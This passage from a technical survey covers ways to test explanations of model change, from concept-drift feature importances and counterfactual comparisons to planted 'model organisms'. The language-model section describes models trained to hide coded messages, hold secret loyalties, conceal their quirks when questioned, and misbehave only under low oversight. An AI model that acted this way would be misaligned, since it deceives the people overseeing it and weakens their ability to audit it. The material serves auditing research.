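Fumagalli and colleagues wanted importances that keep up with a model that learns from one sample at a time. For each new sample they replace a feature's value with one from an earlier sample, record the extra error $\lambda_t$, and update a running average:

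$$\phi_t = (1 - \alpha)\,\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\lambda_t$$

One test switched the Agrawal rule after 10,000 samples. Another, at the same point, swapped the columns of two important features (age and education) with those of two unimportant ones (car and salary). The importances soon moved to the columns that now held the useful values.

Exchanging columns works on real data because the experimenter doesn't need to know the labelling rule. The researchers tried it on *elec2*, a record of whether electricity prices in New South Wales went up or down, by exchanging the model's most important feature with a random one. The importance estimates depended on where the replacement values came from. Drawing them evenly from the whole past skewed the estimates, because the older values in that column belonged to a different feature. Drawing mostly recent values solved the problem.

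The test also has to allow for delay. Fumagalli and colleagues considered values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable. At 0.001, samples from before the change still carry 37% of the weight 1,000 samples later, while at 0.01 they carry almost none. Someone who scored the explanation with $\alpha = 0.001$ shortly after the change would mistake this delay for an incorrect explanation of the model.

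The researchers' "ground truth" in these tests is the same kind of importance, recalculated from scratch at intervals. Agreement with it shows that the fast calculation is accurate, but not that shuffling features is a good way to describe the change.

### Changing the data alone

In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) explain changes in data rather than in a model already in use. They train a new model to predict when each sample arrived, then measure which features help it do so. If the data hasn't changed, the model can predict the arrival time no better than chance.

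Their main test used four synthetic and three real datasets, including Agrawal and the electricity data. They shuffled the samples to remove any existing drift, then changed between one and five features from a random point onwards by setting them to zero, shifting them, adding noise or permuting their values. The score is the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. With a random forest and ordinary permutation importance, the score was 1.00 when one feature was shifted by three standard deviations and 0.67 when five features were. Permuted values were the hardest to detect, and a neural network scored only 0.59 with one permuted feature and 0.51 with five. Permuting a column changes its relationship to the other columns but not its own distribution, so a method that examines features one at a time has little to detect.

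Even here, which features count as changed depends partly on the definition. In a further test, Hinder and colleagues built random networks of features that influence one another and let time act directly on some of them. Features connected to the affected ones also changed, or their correlations did. In one network, time affected 5 features directly, 15 indirectly, and 5 not at all. The random forest scored 0.64 on the whole network and 0.87 on a reduced version without the more distant features. When the researchers counted only the directly affected features and those that feed into them as changed, the gap between the scores on the whole and reduced networks disappeared.

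Two other designs have clearer answers. In a simulated water network where every feature is one pressure sensor, the researchers made two sensors fail, and the feature importances identified those sensors after some delay. In a stream of handwritten digits, they replaced 1 and 3 with 7 and 8 and kept 4 throughout. The method identified only the four exchanged digits as relevant to the change. Keeping one class constant is an easy and useful addition because it tests whether the method reports a change that did not happen.

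These tests do not apply directly to a pair of models. If incomes rise among a bank's applicants but its model ignores income, an explanation of the data should mention income, but an explanation of the model should not.

### What counts as the right answer

Natural drift is at least realistic, and it sometimes comes with a firm prediction. In elec2, the price in the neighbouring state of Victoria is recorded as zero for roughly the first 20,000 of 45,312 samples. A column that never varies cannot help any model, so its importance must be zero during that period. In *iSAGE*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) found that two incremental methods revealed the change in the model after real values appeared, although a plot of the model's performance would have hidden it. The data do not show how important the Victorian price should have become.

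The second of those methods, iSAGE, measures how much better a model does than always predicting the average, and divides this improvement among the features. Each feature's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. The researchers say that a true explanation is not defined for real streams with hidden drift, so they planted the change in the model. They trained six random forests in advance, each on a different Agrawal rule, froze them, and calculated the feature importances for each one. The test stream then switched at random from one rule and its forest to another, so there was a precomputed answer at every moment. When switches were frequent, the mean squared error of iSAGE was 0.034, compared with 0.248 for a method that used the same amount of computation to recalculate everything over the last 500 samples. When switches were rare,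 the errors were 0.015 and 0.061.

This design is the best of those described here for testing importances, because the correct answer comes from the models rather than the data used to train them. That answer still depends on how importance is defined. Muschalik and colleagues compare two versions of iSAGE on Agrawal data in which commission depends on salary. The version that mixes values from unrelated applicants gives commission a clear importance, because the model uses it. The version that preserves the link between the two features gives it almost none, because commission adds no information beyond salary. Each result is correct under its own definition of importance, so an evaluator can't say which version passed without first choosing a definition.

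The table lists the claims that each kind of change can test. None of the changes can test claims about a network's internal representations, because all these experiments measure only a model's outputs.

| Kind of change | What the experimenter knows | Claims it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a synthetic distribution | Which features separate the classes before and after | The new model needs a feature that the old one did not | Whether the method copes with many correlated features |
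| Splitting real data on one feature | Which cases the old model never saw | Adding those cases caused the change, if a refit without them undoes it | Which features the new model relies on |
| Swapping a class | Which distinction the model has to learn | Outputs differ on the new class and not on a class that stayed | Which features carry the distinction |
| Switching the labelling rule | Both rules, and how often they disagree | Where outputs differ, and which features gained or lost importance, if both models are accurate | Same outputs for different reasons, unless the two rules agree on most cases |
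| Exchanging important and unimportant features | Which column took over which role | Reliance moved from one column to another | How much each feature should matter on real data |
| Altering chosen features in the data | Which features changed, and when | Claims about the data | Whether a model in use responded |
| Switching between frozen models | Both models and their precomputed importances | The size and timing of changes in importance | Whether that definition of importance suits the claim |
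| Natural drift | Often only a date or an event | When a change began, and that a constant feature had no effect before it | Almost everything else about the model |

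## Language models trained to have a known change

Researchers plant a known change in a language model by fine-tuning it on a behaviour it did not have before, because it has no labelling rule that they could switch halfway through a data stream. They keep the original as the old model and call the fine-tuned one a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. One of the models in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) brings up submarines when a conversation turns to military matters, so a good explanation of how it differs from the original has to mention submarines.

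### How researchers plant a change

The first step is to choose a *trigger* (the situation that should bring out the behaviour) and a *reaction* (what the model should do in that situation). Triggers can be broad or very narrow. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to flatter every user, and another to hide coded messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. Narrow triggers make harder tests, because a method that runs the original and the trained model on ordinary prompts may never set off the behaviour.

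The next step is to generate training data, and the most direct kind is demonstrations of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues instructed a version of Claude to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with the chosen behaviour. A second model invented 3,000 situations per behaviour and talked to PRISM-4 in each one. Some situations should trigger the behaviour, and others only come close. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to imitate PRISM-4's side of these conversations, along with 3,000 ordinary conversations that keep its behaviour normal elsewhere. Training a model to imitate examples in this way is called *supervised fine-tuning*.

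Synthetic documents describe a behaviour instead of demonstrating it. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed that behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. After training on these documents, Llama showed the behaviour when its instructions identified it as PRISM-4. The change may depend on that instruction, so a fair comparison with the original Llama requires giving it to both models.

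Researchers can also train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In the cake-baking pairs of Szablewski and colleagues, the two responses differ only in a single fact, such as an oven temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F. The usual method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, it minimises

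$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{h'(y_c \mid x)}{h(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{h'(y_r \mid x)}{h(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $h(y \mid x)$ and $h'(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the old and new models give to a response, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while both responses become less likely. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports this problem in models trained to choose aggressive treatments for young patients. With the plain loss, the models chose the aggressive option for an average of 17.3% of young patients, compared with 29.6% for the original model, and 43.3% of the responses contained no readable answer. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response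 raised the rate of aggressive choices to 62.7%.

Many models trained in these ways admit to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted models that would conceal it, so they used another model to extract confessions, rewrote the confessions as harmless answers, and trained on the results. For some models they used only imitation of the rewritten answers, and for the rest they used *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. The concealment training plants a second change, so an explanation that the new model evades questions about itself would be right, even if the answer key lists only the original behaviour.

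Finally, the researchers have to check that the behaviour appears when triggered and not otherwise. This takes two rates:

$$r = P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{trigger present}), \qquad r_c = P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{trigger absent})$$

Both rates mean little without the original model's rates for comparison. One of the submarine models mentions submarines in 80.5% of its responses to military prompts, but the original model already does so in 20.7%. The planted change is an increase of about 60 percentage points in an existing behavior.

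A high $r_c$ means that the behaviour leaks into situations where it does not belong. Szablewski and colleagues found average leakage of 0.14% on 1,000 general prompts in their main set of trained models. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the medical question stays the same and only the patient's age, gender or race changes. A model that recommended low doses to everyone would fail this test but could pass one made up of questions unrelated to medicine, such as questions about holidays and homework.

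Researchers can also train a control model, which serves the same purpose as the placebo of Ciaperoni and colleagues. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that misbehave, for example by failing to mention a safety risk or stopping partway through a task, only when their instructions suggest little oversight. Each has a control trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers.

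Even when a planted behaviour passes every check, training may have changed the model in other ways. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned conversations with the first version of their models, they found that some models continued past the end of a response and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the sampled conversations, almost all of them with KTO models. The cause was a bug that put a user's message where the assistant's response should have been in, on average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. Correcting the data and retraining cut the rate in the worst model from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Before the correction, an explanation that reported the invented messages would have been true, but a scorer who had only the list of planted behaviours would have marked it wrong.

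### Public collections

Of the collections described here, AuditBench has the widest range of behaviours. Its 14 behaviours include agreeing with users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, by planting it with either demonstrations or documents and then applying one of the two kinds of training against confession. They built the models to test auditing, where an investigator tries to find out what is wrong with a single model. But the original Llama is public, so anyone can pair it with each of these models.

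Their results show why tools should be tested on models trained in more than one way. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Averaged over the available tools, at least one guess was right in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and imitation of the rewritten answers, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained with demonstrations and KTO to have the same behaviours. Tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the second, so a researcher who had tested them only on the first group would have recommended them.

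Other collections are narrower. Minder and colleagues used 33 models, some from earlier research, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Zhong and colleagues released Pando in 2026. Its models follow a hidden rule when they answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car with certain attributes. Wang and colleagues also trained a clinical collection with three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients.

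| Collection | Models | Planted behaviours | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, plus versions of Qwen 3 14B | 14, from flattery to secret loyalties | Demonstrations or documents, then training against confession |
| Minder and colleagues | 33, with 1 to 32 billion parameters | False facts (20 models), harmful advice (6), a secret-word game (6), a love of cats (1) | Documents, narrow sets of chat examples, or lists of numbers |
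| *The Model Organism Lottery* | 61 versions of OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, plus 96 distilled students | False facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, a fixation on submarines | Seven methods, then distillation |
| Pando | 80 versions of Gemma 2 2B in the sample that Wang and colleagues retrained | Hidden yes-or-no decision rules | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO for the retrained versions |
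| Clinical collection of Wang and colleagues | 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that passed the behaviour checks | Three demographic biases | Supervised fine-tuning or DPO, some with chat data or merging |
| *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* | 5 versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a control | Five kinds of misbehaviour under low oversight | Low-rank adapters |

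### Why planted changes may be too easy to find

Most of these models were trained on a narrow dataset. A commercial update usually involves many kinds of data and many goals, so its effects may be much more diffuse. If narrow training leaves an obvious trace, a method can score well by finding that trace and still fail on a commercial update.

Minder and colleagues found such a mark in the average difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text. They suspect it comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking whether or not the text is about it. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, but only along the direction of the average difference. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in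 two of them, as expected if the direction came from overfitting. In the third, the result on web text was unclear because the two models' activations had become too different.

They also compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before any chat training, so the difference included everything the models had learned about being an assistant. The narrow training was still easy to identify, while chat training alone left little or no readable trace. This is good evidence that narrow training differs from broad training, at least for methods based on average activations.

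Minder and colleagues tested whether mixing unrelated text into the training data would reduce this problem. They kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. One web sample for every ten documents already weakened the trace a lot, and at equal amounts an agent that read the activation differences could no longer identify the topic reliably. The added text also weakened the false beliefs, especially in the smallest Llama model, so the trace may have been harder to read partly because the change was smaller.

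Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, urge caution about extending results from narrow training to other settings, but they also point out that narrow training is sometimes used in practice. OpenAI, for example, lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data and deploy the result. A narrowly trained model is a fair test of explanations of that kind of change. Their caution applies much more strongly when evaluators draw conclusions about a new release from a large developer.

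### *The Model Organism Lottery*

Szablewski and colleagues asked how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. For each of their three behaviours, they made six models by fine-tuning a finished chat model on demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Because OLMo 2's developers have published its training data, they could make the seventh by going back to an earlier stage of the model and repeating its original DPO training, which uses about 378,000 preference pairs, after changing or adding fewer than 2.5% of the pairs. This *integrated* method is the closest of the seven to how a developer might introduce a behaviour by accident.

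The researchers trained one model for each combination of seven methods, three behaviours and two base models, making 42. They then retrained the OLMo cake-baking models twice with the data in a different order, which added 14, and remade five of the submarine models from newly generated data, for a total of 61.

A model may be easier to interpret simply because it shows a behaviour more often. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a behaviour had similar *expression rates*, their term for the rate $r$ above. On 435 test prompts, almost all versions had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers also gave ordinary responses from each model to a language model that was not told what to look for. It often detected something odd about the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers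 left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results for both base models.

This matching improves on earlier collections, but it is still fairly loose for the Italian-food models. The original OLMo favours Italian food in 3.0% of its responses to food prompts, and the planted versions do so in 9.2% to 14.5%. The increase over the original therefore ranges from 6.2 to 11.5 percentage points, so the largest is nearly twice the smallest. The same tolerance matters less for the cake-baking models, whose rates range from roughly 23% to 31%.

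The researchers then used four methods to try to read the planted behaviour from the difference between the two models' activations. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Steering* and the *logit lens* had both been used by Minder and colleagues. Steering adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes, and the logit lens is the simplest way of translating the difference into tokens. The *Jacobian lens* also translates it into tokens, but corrects for what later layers would do. For the oracles and steering, a language model that did not know the behaviour had to guess it from the output, and a judge graded the guess.

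The differences between training methods were large. In the last layer of the OLMo submarine models, the logit lens put 3.4% of its probability on tokens related to the behaviour in the integrated version and 68.7% in the version trained on demonstrations alone. The integrated version nevertheless showed the behaviour slightly more often (80.5% against 75.2%). It also had the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in almost every comparison. The ranking of the other training methods changed from one behaviour to the next, and sometimes from one base model to the other. Retraining with the data in a different order changed the results little, which suggests that the differences are not just noise. However, the researchers checked this only on the cake-baking models, which were already hard to read.

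The biggest drop came from *distillation*, in which one model (the student) is trained to imitate the responses of another (the teacher). Szablewski and colleagues used each planted model as a teacher, along with models that were only instructed to show the behaviour. They trained 96 students, half with unrelated data mixed in. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa, because a student built on the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

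On average, activation oracles led to the right behaviour in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models and in 16.3% for their students, at matched expression rates. The students' scores depended heavily on how their teachers had learned the behaviour:

| Teacher's training | Oracle accuracy for its students |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| DPO after the original training | 6.0% |
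| Integrated DPO | 4.8% |

The integrated models scored 10.8%. A student of an ordinary DPO teacher is therefore at least as hard to read, and making one takes far less compute because nobody has to repeat a full stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data have an unnatural style that leaves its own traces in the model, while a student learns the behaviour only from text in its teacher's normal style. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. It is also unclear whether distilled students are more realistic or just harder to read, since some behaviours in real models may well be as easy to read as those of the teachers.

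The results for dilution are much less consistent than those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered oracle accuracy twice, substantially raised it twice, and made almost no difference four times. Mixing unrelated data into the students' training lowered accuracy by 17.4 points for students of demonstration-trained teachers but raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers. However, diluted models tended to be harder to read with the logit lens.

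Diluting the data does not guarantee a harder test, and the two studies probably conflict partly because they held different things constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of false-fact documents and let the strength of the belief fall. Szablewski and colleagues fixed the expression rate, which can require much more training on the behaviour. Their cake-baking OLMo model trained with diluted DPO saw 13,504 examples, half of them about cakes, while the undiluted version reached a similar rate after 2,688. The diluted model therefore saw about two and a half times as many examples of the behaviour. Neither design isolates dilution completely, but matching the expression rate is closer to what an evaluator needs, since a test model has to show the behaviour at a useful rate anyway.

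All of these models have about a billion parameters, and their quirks are harmless. A larger model that had learned to deceive might represent its behaviour quite differently.

### What makes a planted model realistic

A training method can also do damage that the expression rate doesn't show. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, calls for more natural model organisms because many released ones follow instructions less well than the models they came from. Wang and colleagues turned this concern into a set of measurements. Besides the behaviour rates $r$ and $r_c$, they measure general knowledge with the multiple-choice test MMLU and the quality of conversation with MT-Bench, which an LLM judge scores. The other two measures are about naturalness. One is the share of tokens decoded from the average activation difference that relate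 to the planted behaviour. For the other, both models reason through the same school mathematics problems, and a judge has to tell which model wrote which solution. If the judge is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the score is

$$\min\big(2(1 - d),\, 1\big)$$

A judge that can only guess ($d = 0.5$) gives the model a perfect 1, and one that is always right gives it 0.

The researchers first applied these measures to 80 Pando models. The original Pando models scored 0.467 on naturalness of reasoning, meaning the judge recognised them about 77% of the time, and their MT-Bench score was only 85.7% of the original Gemma's. One reason may be that their creators had trained them to output a single "yes" or "no". They gave no explanation of their decisions when asked for one. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 on the same hidden rules with DPO, and knowledge, conversation and reasoning all improved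 significantly.

They then gave an agent the output of nine interpretability tools and scored how well it recovered each rule. With the logit lens, rules became easier to recover in the models whose general ability improved most after retraining. Changes in the validation measures explained an extra 25% of the variation in how much the agent's success changed.

The same pattern appeared in 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Logit lens performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, 0.61 with MT-Bench and 0.58 with natural reasoning. Models that remained more like the original were easier to read. This counts against the expectation, suggested by the results for integrated training, that realistic models are harder to read.

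The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of realism. Szablewski and colleagues made the training process more realistic by hiding the behaviour among hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues measured whether the finished model still works like a normal one. A badly damaged model may be hard to read simply because its activations no longer correspond to sensible words. If so, a method's failure on that model is little evidence of how it would perform on an undamaged one.

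However, the correlations are weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, because a correlation across all 19 models could partly reflect which behaviour each model has. The models cover only three behaviours, and in the original measurements, relevant tokens received no more than 2.4% of the logit lens's probability in any cake-baking or Italian-food model, far less than in most of the submarine models.

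The clinical models suggest that realism in this second sense can make a planted change either easier or harder to read, depending on the behaviour. Among models with the race bias, those with higher medical accuracy tended to have more bias-related tokens in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49), while among models with the gender bias, those that were better at conversation tended to have fewer (−0.40).

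Wang and colleagues found that DPO preserved more medical accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, by between 0.10 and 0.17 on a scale where the original model scores 1. Mixing in general chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the chat data. With one dataset, 11.1% of solutions contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data by default, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. It makes sense to check for a readable trace before adding data. The clinical models trained without added data had almost no trace to remove (they scored at least 0.989 out of 1 on that measure). Some cake-baking models trained on documents scored only 0.75 to 0.78, and for those, adding data may be worth the drawbacks.

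A cheaper repair is to merge the trained model back toward the original by averaging their weights:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\mathrm{old}} + q\,W_{\mathrm{trained}}$$

The merged model is the trained model at $q = 1$ and the original at $q = 0$. With a low-rank adapter, merging only means multiplying the adapter's contribution by $q$. In one model with the age bias, the rate of aggressive treatment was 72% before merging and about 75% at $q = 0.8$, but it fell below the required 60% at $q = 0.6$. As $q$ decreased from 1 to 0.6, medical accuracy and natural reasoning moved back toward the original's level. The average benefit of merging was modest. It raised the mean score across the five validation measures from 0.958 to 0.970 for DPO models with the age bias, and by less for the other two biases. Merging is still worth trying because it takes almost no computing time.

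### Choosing models for a test

Someone who wants to test a method for explaining changes can turn these findings into a procedure:

1. Choose at least three behaviours that differ in how openly they show. When the clinical models gave a biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age only 9%. A test with the race bias alone would flatter any method that reads responses.
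2. Plant each behaviour in several ways. A reasonable minimum is documents, demonstrations, preference pairs and a student distilled from a DPO-trained teacher. If the original model's training data are public, add an integrated version.
3. Match the versions of each behaviour on how far the expression rate rises above the old model's, since the old model may already show the behaviour sometimes. With 435 prompts per model and rates near 30%, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 6 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,800 prompts.
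4. Measure leakage on general prompts and on prompts that differ from the triggering ones only in the trigger itself.
5. Compare each planted model with the original on knowledge, conversation and reasoning. If it has lost much ability, retrain it or merge it back toward the original and measure the behaviour again. Then read a sample of its responses for changes that nobody planned, and add any that recur to the answer key.
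6. Report the method's score for each behaviour and training method separately. A method that scores 80% on document-trained models and 10% on distilled students averages 45%, a figure that describes neither.

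## Scoring explanations of how a classifier changed

Explanations of how a small classifier changed usually compare counterfactuals or give rules for where the old and new models disagree. Rules are easier to score, because an evaluator can count how often the models disagree on the cases each rule covers. A comparison of counterfactuals gives the size and direction of a difference, so the evaluator also needs to know the true difference.

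### Comparing two counterfactuals

Let $\delta$ and $\delta'$ be the changes that turn an input $x$ into its closest counterfactual under the old and new models. Artelt and colleagues compare them in three ways. The first is a list of the absolute differences $|\delta_l - \delta'_l|$, one for each feature $l$, which a loan officer can read directly. The other two condense the comparison into one number, either the Euclidean distance or the cosine of the angle between the changes:

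$$\|\delta - \delta'\|_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos\angle(\delta, \delta') = \frac{\delta^\top \delta'}{\|\delta\|_2\,\|\delta'\|_2}$$

The cosine is 1 if both models require the same mix of changes and 0 if the two changes are at right angles. Artelt and colleagues see two advantages in it. It reflects whether different features have to change, which they find more interesting than whether the same features have to change slightly more. It also always lies between −1 and 1, so its values are comparable across inputs.

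The cosine can miss changes that matter to the bank. Suppose an applicant needed an extra £15,000 of income for the old model to approve them, and needs an extra £20,000 for the new one. The direction is the same, so the cosine is 1, but the Euclidean distance is £5,000. Both measures depend on the units of the features, so the evaluator should put the features on a common scale first.

### Two theorems about linear models

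For linear classifiers, there is a true difference to compare with. Let the old model be $h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w^\top x)$ and the new one $h'(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w'^\top x)$, where both weight vectors have length 1. The angle between $w$ and $w'$ then describes how far the decision boundary has turned. Artelt and colleagues prove that the closest counterfactuals $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$ and $x'_{\mathrm{cf}}$ of a single input reveal this angle:

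$$\cos\angle(w, w') = \frac{(x_{\mathrm{cf}} - x)^\top (x'_{\mathrm{cf}} - x)}{\|x_{\mathrm{cf}} - x\|_2\,\|x'_{\mathrm{cf}} - x\|_2}$$

This follows from the earlier formula for the closest counterfactual, $x - (w^\top x)\,w$. The change from $x$ to the counterfactual is a multiple of $w$, so it gives the direction of $w$.

Take the earlier example again, with $w = (1, 0)$, $w' = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $x = (2, 1)$. The old model's score for $x$ is 2 and the new model's is 2.2, so both predict +1. The changes are

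$$-2\,(1, 0) = (-2, 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -2.2\,(0.8, 0.6) = (-1.76, -1.32)$$

and they lead to the boundary points (0, 1) and (0.24, −0.32). The cosine between the changes is 3.52 / (2 × 2.2) = 0.8, the same as between the weights. The boundary points are about 1.34 apart.

The angle has to be measured from $x$. The cosine between the boundary points themselves is −0.32 / (1 × 0.4) = −0.8, which would suggest that the two models are nearly opposite. But that calculation measures the angle from the origin, which has nothing to do with the applicant.

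The formula also needs a condition that the theorem leaves out. Each change is $-(w^\top x)\,w$, so its direction reverses when the model's prediction reverses. At $x = (1, -2)$, the old model predicts +1 and the new one predicts −1. The changes are (−1, 0) and (0.32, 0.24), and their cosine is −0.8, although neither model's weights have changed. Artelt and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their explanations only for inputs that both models classify correctly. On other inputs, multiplying the cosine by $h(x)\,h'(x)$ corrects the sign.

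The second theorem limits how far a counterfactual can move:

$$\|x_{\mathrm{cf}} - x'_{\mathrm{cf}}\|_2 \le \sqrt{8}\,\|x\|_2\,\sqrt{1 - \cos\angle(w, w')}$$

In the example the limit is $\sqrt{8} \times \sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{0.2}$, or about 2.83, well above the actual distance of 1.34. A tighter limit follows from the fact that each closest counterfactual is the projection of $x$ onto a boundary. Two such projections can differ by at most $\|x\|_2 \sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the weight vectors. In the example this is $\sqrt{5} \times 0.6$, or 1.34, which equals the actual distance because there are only two features. The published limit is always at least twice the tighter one.

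Together, these results make a good test of an explanation tool. An evaluator can choose two linear models, run the tool on both and check whether it returns the correct angle. A distance above the limit means a search has failed. The limit applies only to boundaries through the origin, since an update that adds a constant to the score moves every counterfactual without changing the weights.

The first theorem also assumes that "closest" means closest in Euclidean distance. *ReasonX* instead minimises the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to alter as few features as possible. In the example, such a search would change only the first feature, from 2 to 0 under the old model and from 2 to −0.75 under the new one. The cosine would be 1, so it would not detect that the boundary had turned.

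A cosine close to 1 can also be misleading. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, two linear models at an angle $\theta$ disagree on a fraction $\theta/180°$ of them. At 10 degrees the cosine is 0.985, which looks like no change, but the models disagree on 5.6% of inputs. Reporting the angle is clearer.

The most extreme failure occurs when an update swaps the two classes ($w' = -w$). Every decision reverses, but the boundary doesn't move, so every counterfactual stays the same and the distance is zero. Comparing the two models' predictions would reveal the reversal immediately.

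Artelt and colleagues argue that the results also matter for nonlinear models, since any model is approximately linear in a small enough region. That is reasonable for smooth boundaries, but a decision tree's boundary consists of steps. Even if an update moves those steps only slightly, the closest counterfactual may switch from changing income to changing the loan amount.

### Choosing which inputs to show

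Nobody can read a comparison for every applicant, so Artelt and colleagues propose an *interest function* that ranks inputs by how much their explanations differ. It should be zero everywhere only if the two boundaries are identical, and it should be higher where the explanations differ more. With $a$ and $b$ as the changes from $x$ to its two counterfactuals, their preferred version is

$$i(x) = 2 - \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

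where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. An earlier version uses the angle between the counterfactual points and makes the mistake described above. It gives the worked example a score of 2.8, compared with 1.2 for the preferred version.

The preferred version has two faults of its own. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so identical explanations score about 1 instead of the required 0. This does no harm to the ranking. The other fault does. Artelt and colleagues want inputs on a decision boundary to count as uninteresting, because the counterfactual there is almost the same as the input. But when $a$ is zero the fraction is zero and the score is 2, which is higher than that of the worked example. If $\varepsilon$ is small, this affects only inputs very close to a boundary. A small change to the formula fixes both faults:

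$$i(x) = \frac{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2 - a^\top b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

This is 0 for identical directions and on the boundary, and close to one minus the cosine elsewhere.

Ranking thousands of inputs would take two counterfactual searches for each, so Artelt and colleagues use an approximation. If the classifier is the sign of a smooth function $f$, they replace the search with a single step:

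$$x_{\mathrm{cf}} \approx x - \eta\,h(x)\,\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. The unknown step size $\eta$ makes almost no difference to the angle between the two changes, so the ranking needs only two gradients per input. The shortcut is useless for decision trees, whose output is constant almost everywhere. It also doesn't measure how far away the boundary is, and if the boundary is curved, the gradient may not point towards its nearest part.

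An interest function is useful for finding examples for a person to inspect, but it should not select the inputs for an evaluation. Suppose an update changed nothing substantial and the measured differences on 200 inputs are normally distributed noise. The ten largest will still average about two standard deviations above the mean, so an evaluator who scored only those ten would report a clear change.

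The evaluator can remove the part of this bias that comes from the counterfactual search by repeating the search from a new random starting point and scoring the second result. Removing noise from training requires retraining the models. For any claim about the update as a whole, the evaluator should score a random sample of inputs. A loan officer who sees the ten selected cases should also see how they compare with the typical case.

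### Non-unique and implausible counterfactuals

Artelt and colleagues' definition assumes that each input has one counterfactual under each model, or that the software has a fixed rule for breaking ties. In *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, Stępka and Stefanowski (2025) find a counterfactual for each case, group nearby cases that need similar changes, and give each group one shared change. They then use the cosine to compare the groups' changes before and after an update. The assumption failed when they used the search method of Wachter and colleagues, because different random seeds led to very different counterfactuals and therefore to different groups. They switched to a method that also requires counterfactuals to be plausible.

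An evaluator can measure this instability by explaining the old model twice with different seeds. If the two sets of counterfactuals are typically 0.5 apart, a distance of 0.6 between the old and new models' counterfactuals is little evidence of a change.

The groups also depend on the data, so they, and hence the explanation, can change even if the model hardly does. In one test by Stępka and Stefanowski, a cluster of cases disappeared from the data, but the two models' predictions remained almost identical. Sensitivity to the data suits their purpose of explaining drift, and they report changes in the data and in the predictions alongside the explanation. To test a claim about the models alone, an evaluator should give both models the same inputs.

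Some counterfactuals are unique but meaningless. Artelt and colleagues note that the closest counterfactual is very often *adversarial*, meaning that a tiny change with no real significance flips the prediction. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, use two measures of plausibility that can filter these out. One is the share of the 15 nearest recent cases that have the desired label:

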